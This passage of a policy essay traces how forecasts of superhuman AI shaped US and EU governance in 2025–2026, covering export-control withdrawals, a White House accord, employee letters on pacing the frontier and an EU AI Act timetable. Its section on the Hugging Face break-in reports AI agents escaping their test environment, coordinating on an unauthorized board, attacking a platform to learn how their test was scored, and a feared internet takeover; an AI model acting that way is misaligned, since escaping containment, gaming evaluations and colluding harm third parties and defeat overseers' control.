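Forecasts of superhuman AI played at most a small part in the effort to remove the provision. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led it, wanted states to be able to protect their citizens until Congress passed laws on children's online safety and privacy. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican in the House, came closer to a forecaster's argument when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. That is a good reason against restricting the states until 2035, whether or not one expects AGI soon.

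In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. The letter had over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, but no leader of an AI company had signed it at the time. Two months later Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, after the Senate had refused to block them.

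### Mythos and the June measures

The change in 2026 began in April, when Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 4 May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee testing of powerful models before release. The next day, Hardin (2026) called Mythos a "wakeup call" in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, *White House working group on AI*.

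Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a similar account in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that people who saw where AI was heading had found it hard to convince most policymakers that anything but a hands-off approach made sense, because the models of the time looked too ordinary. He thinks Mythos changed this by making the risks undeniable. Amodei sells Mythos, so he has reason to stress how powerful it is. But he and the Future of Life Institute had both been forecasting transformative AI for years, and both credited the hacking when they could have claimed that their warnings had finally worked.

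In June Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it created no licensing requirement. Amodei thought it should go further and wanted mandatory tests for four dangers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026): cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Mythos had demonstrated only the danger of cyberattacks, so support for the other three tests relied more on forecasts.

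On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials judged that it had similar capabilities. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare, argues that the government had created a licensing system in practice.

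These were the strictest limits the American government had placed on AI developers, and they came from an administration that had campaigned against regulation. They also show that a government can act within days if it already has the legal power. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so officials used an export law, and could lift the restrictions as easily as they had imposed them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

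In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

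OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development afterwards, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

The break-in came too late to explain the June measures, but it helps to explain the accord that followed in September. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents it as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. The one-page document calls for four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board, and mentions possible later laws. *White House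 unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

Despite its name, the accord is poor evidence that the White House believed forecasts of superhuman AI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence". In official American usage the term now covers existing chatbots, so counting references to superintelligence in government documents will greatly overestimate how many officials are thinking about machines that outperform people.

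California responded in November with a lawsuit against OpenAI that did not depend on any prediction about superhuman AI. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

### The plan to pace the frontier

A forecast did persuade many people inside the AI companies to call for government action. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatories and stresses that they were asking for mechanisms, not an immediate slowdown. According to Notebookcheck, their main premise is that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.

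Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* divides the letter's argument into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. Only the first is about timing, so a government could accept it and still reject the letter because it doubts one of the others.

The signatories also said that companies had not slowed down on their own because each was under competitive pressure not to be the first to do so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem as the same prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier. In June, Clark had compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026).

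Amodei joined the call in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. So even in his own account, a forecast and an incident worked together. He proposed three steps:

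1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where such agreements might be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

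Amodei did not support the 2023 pause letter, and still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because models that could barely act as agents couldn't teach researchers much about controlling agents. But his objection applies only to pausing research in 2023. Governments could have spent the next three years developing ways to verify a slowdown, which the employees' letter says the world still lacks.

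At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed some training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

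Waits of this length could add up. To use invented numbers, if top-expert-dominating AI were three generations of models away and each generation took four months, adding two or three months to each would turn 12 months into 18 to 21. That delay of six to nine months matches David Sacks's estimate of America's lead over China. The delay would be shorter if developers got useful work done while they waited, but the example explains why someone who cares mostly about the lead would find even a modest speed limit hard to accept.

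Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. In October he had made a more specific complaint about a bill that Anthropic wrote, which would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected the threshold to cover startups eventually. Changing the threshold could fix that problem, but the charge of regulatory capture is an objection to Anthropic writing the law at all.

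Critics of the AI industry share some of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and writes that nothing about the AI future is inevitable. Sacks also distrusts Anthropic but thinks the companies have already accepted responsibility for safety, whereas Karpf thinks regulation can change what they build.

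By September, the heads of rival AI companies were more receptive to a slowdown than the White House was. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's proposals that month, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". The claim in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic is therefore too broad.

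### Restraint and racing

Amodei's position shows how one forecast can support both racing to build AI and slowing down. Anthropic has long justified building dangerous technology by arguing that "if powerful AI is coming regardless" (quoted in Lawfare), safety-focused companies should be at the frontier. Amodei now uses the speed of progress to argue for slowing down, but he still says that authoritarian states must not build AI first and wants to keep export controls on China. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the same mixture in his June essay, which calls for binding audits and treats AI as a strategic weapon.

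These views can be consistent. A country might slow its own companies while using chip controls to slow its rival even more. But the combination makes the third step of Amodei's plan harder, because China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back.

Foreign policy specialists tend to interpret the forecast in terms of power. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and transform geopolitics if AI keeps improving predictably with scale, as many lab leaders expect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* expresses doubt that the race can slow down, because a pause would require extremely complex arms control.

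Even so, the United States and China have taken some small steps towards cooperation. In May 2026 Trump said that he and President Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" (Salvador, 2026, *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*). In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but it does not slow AI development in either country.

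### Jobs, electricity bills and children

AI became a prominent issue in the midterm elections of 3 November. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that people blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Voters were already experiencing some of these problems, or thought they were, and could worry about all of them without expecting superhuman AI.

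Amodei thinks hostility to data centers is largely an outlet for wider economic fears. If he is right, the hostility should persist even where AI companies cover the full increase in people's electricity bills. The theory is also convenient for the head of an AI company, because it suggests that objections to the company's data centers are really about something else.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the publication Transformer, judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and those that favored safety did well. Transformer thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although it would need Trump's signature.

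A Congress elected over electricity prices may still pass a law about superhuman AI. Members who want to be seen to act on AI need a bill to vote for, and they could take some of its provisions from the employees' letter and Amodei's outline. In that case, job fears and electricity prices would have put AI on the agenda, and forecasts would have influenced what the law contained. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the military news site Defense One on 19 November that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. The new forecasts are therefore at least reaching people who work in government, but they are too recent to have led to a law.

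### The European Union's timetable

The EU's AI Act is a useful comparison because its duties take effect on dates that lawmakers fixed in 2024:

- February 2025: bans on a few uses of AI
- August 2025: duties for developers of new general-purpose models
- August 2026: power for the European Commission to enforce those duties with fines
- August 2027: the same duties for models that were on the market before August 2025

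The Act's recitals, in which lawmakers explain their reasons, include direct evidence that warnings about advanced AI influenced the law. Recital 110 lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of the most capable models, along with models copying themselves or training other models, but gives no dates for these risks.

In May 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that people had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026. She used this change to argue for a more flexible EU budget. Six months later the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems by up to sixteen months, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

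The high-risk duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the Commission did not propose postponing the duties for the most capable models, so the proposed delay was not necessarily hypocritical. Still, the episode shows that a leader can accept a very short timeline without concluding that rules should come sooner.

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the number that Sacks objected to in Anthropic's bill. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law, but the dates are harder to change. If an SAR arrives in 2027, the last of the duties on older models will take effect in the same year. Few of the lawmakers who chose that schedule can have expected an SAR so soon.

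### What foreign policy experts expect

More than 80% of respondents to a 2026 survey expected AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent, according to Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed its members and partner institutes between 30 April and 16 June and received 362 responses. Eighty-four percent of those who gave a location were in North America, and only 39% rated themselves as familiar with technical developments in AI, so the results mainly reflect the views of American foreign policy professionals.

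The two most striking survey results are reported inconsistently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that only 5% expect domestic institutions to keep up with AI, while Brandt and Segal report that only 5% think institutions are keeping up now. The CFR article also reports that over 70% named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. In the fuller results, over 70% thought that an accident or a binding treaty would make governance more coherent. An expert could think that an accident would have this effect without thinking it the most likely trigger.

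The Hugging Face break-in, a month after the survey closed, was a mild test of this theory. It led to a voluntary accord and a lawsuit, but no federal law. Nobody was hurt, so the theory's supporters can reasonably say it wasn't the kind of accident they meant.

Pessimism about governance could discourage legislators and officials from attempting it. If a bill needs twenty sponsors and each legislator will commit only when she expects nineteen others to do so, a survey whose respondents expect governance to fail gives every legislator a reason to keep waiting. An official who believes that only an accident will bring change may also wait for one before acting.

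But the survey did not measure effort, and its respondents did not seem to think rules were useless. Most expected a treaty to help if countries signed one, but doubted whether countries would. In the local officials' survey, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI and 30% felt adequately informed, yet support for regulation rose. These officials may have needed training more than encouragement, as 57% thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

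Expecting an accident can be a reason to work harder on legislation beforehand. A bill to strengthen US drug laws had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans, and the deaths made the bill popular. Because its supporters had spent four years on it, Congress already had a proposal to work from, and the next year it required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.
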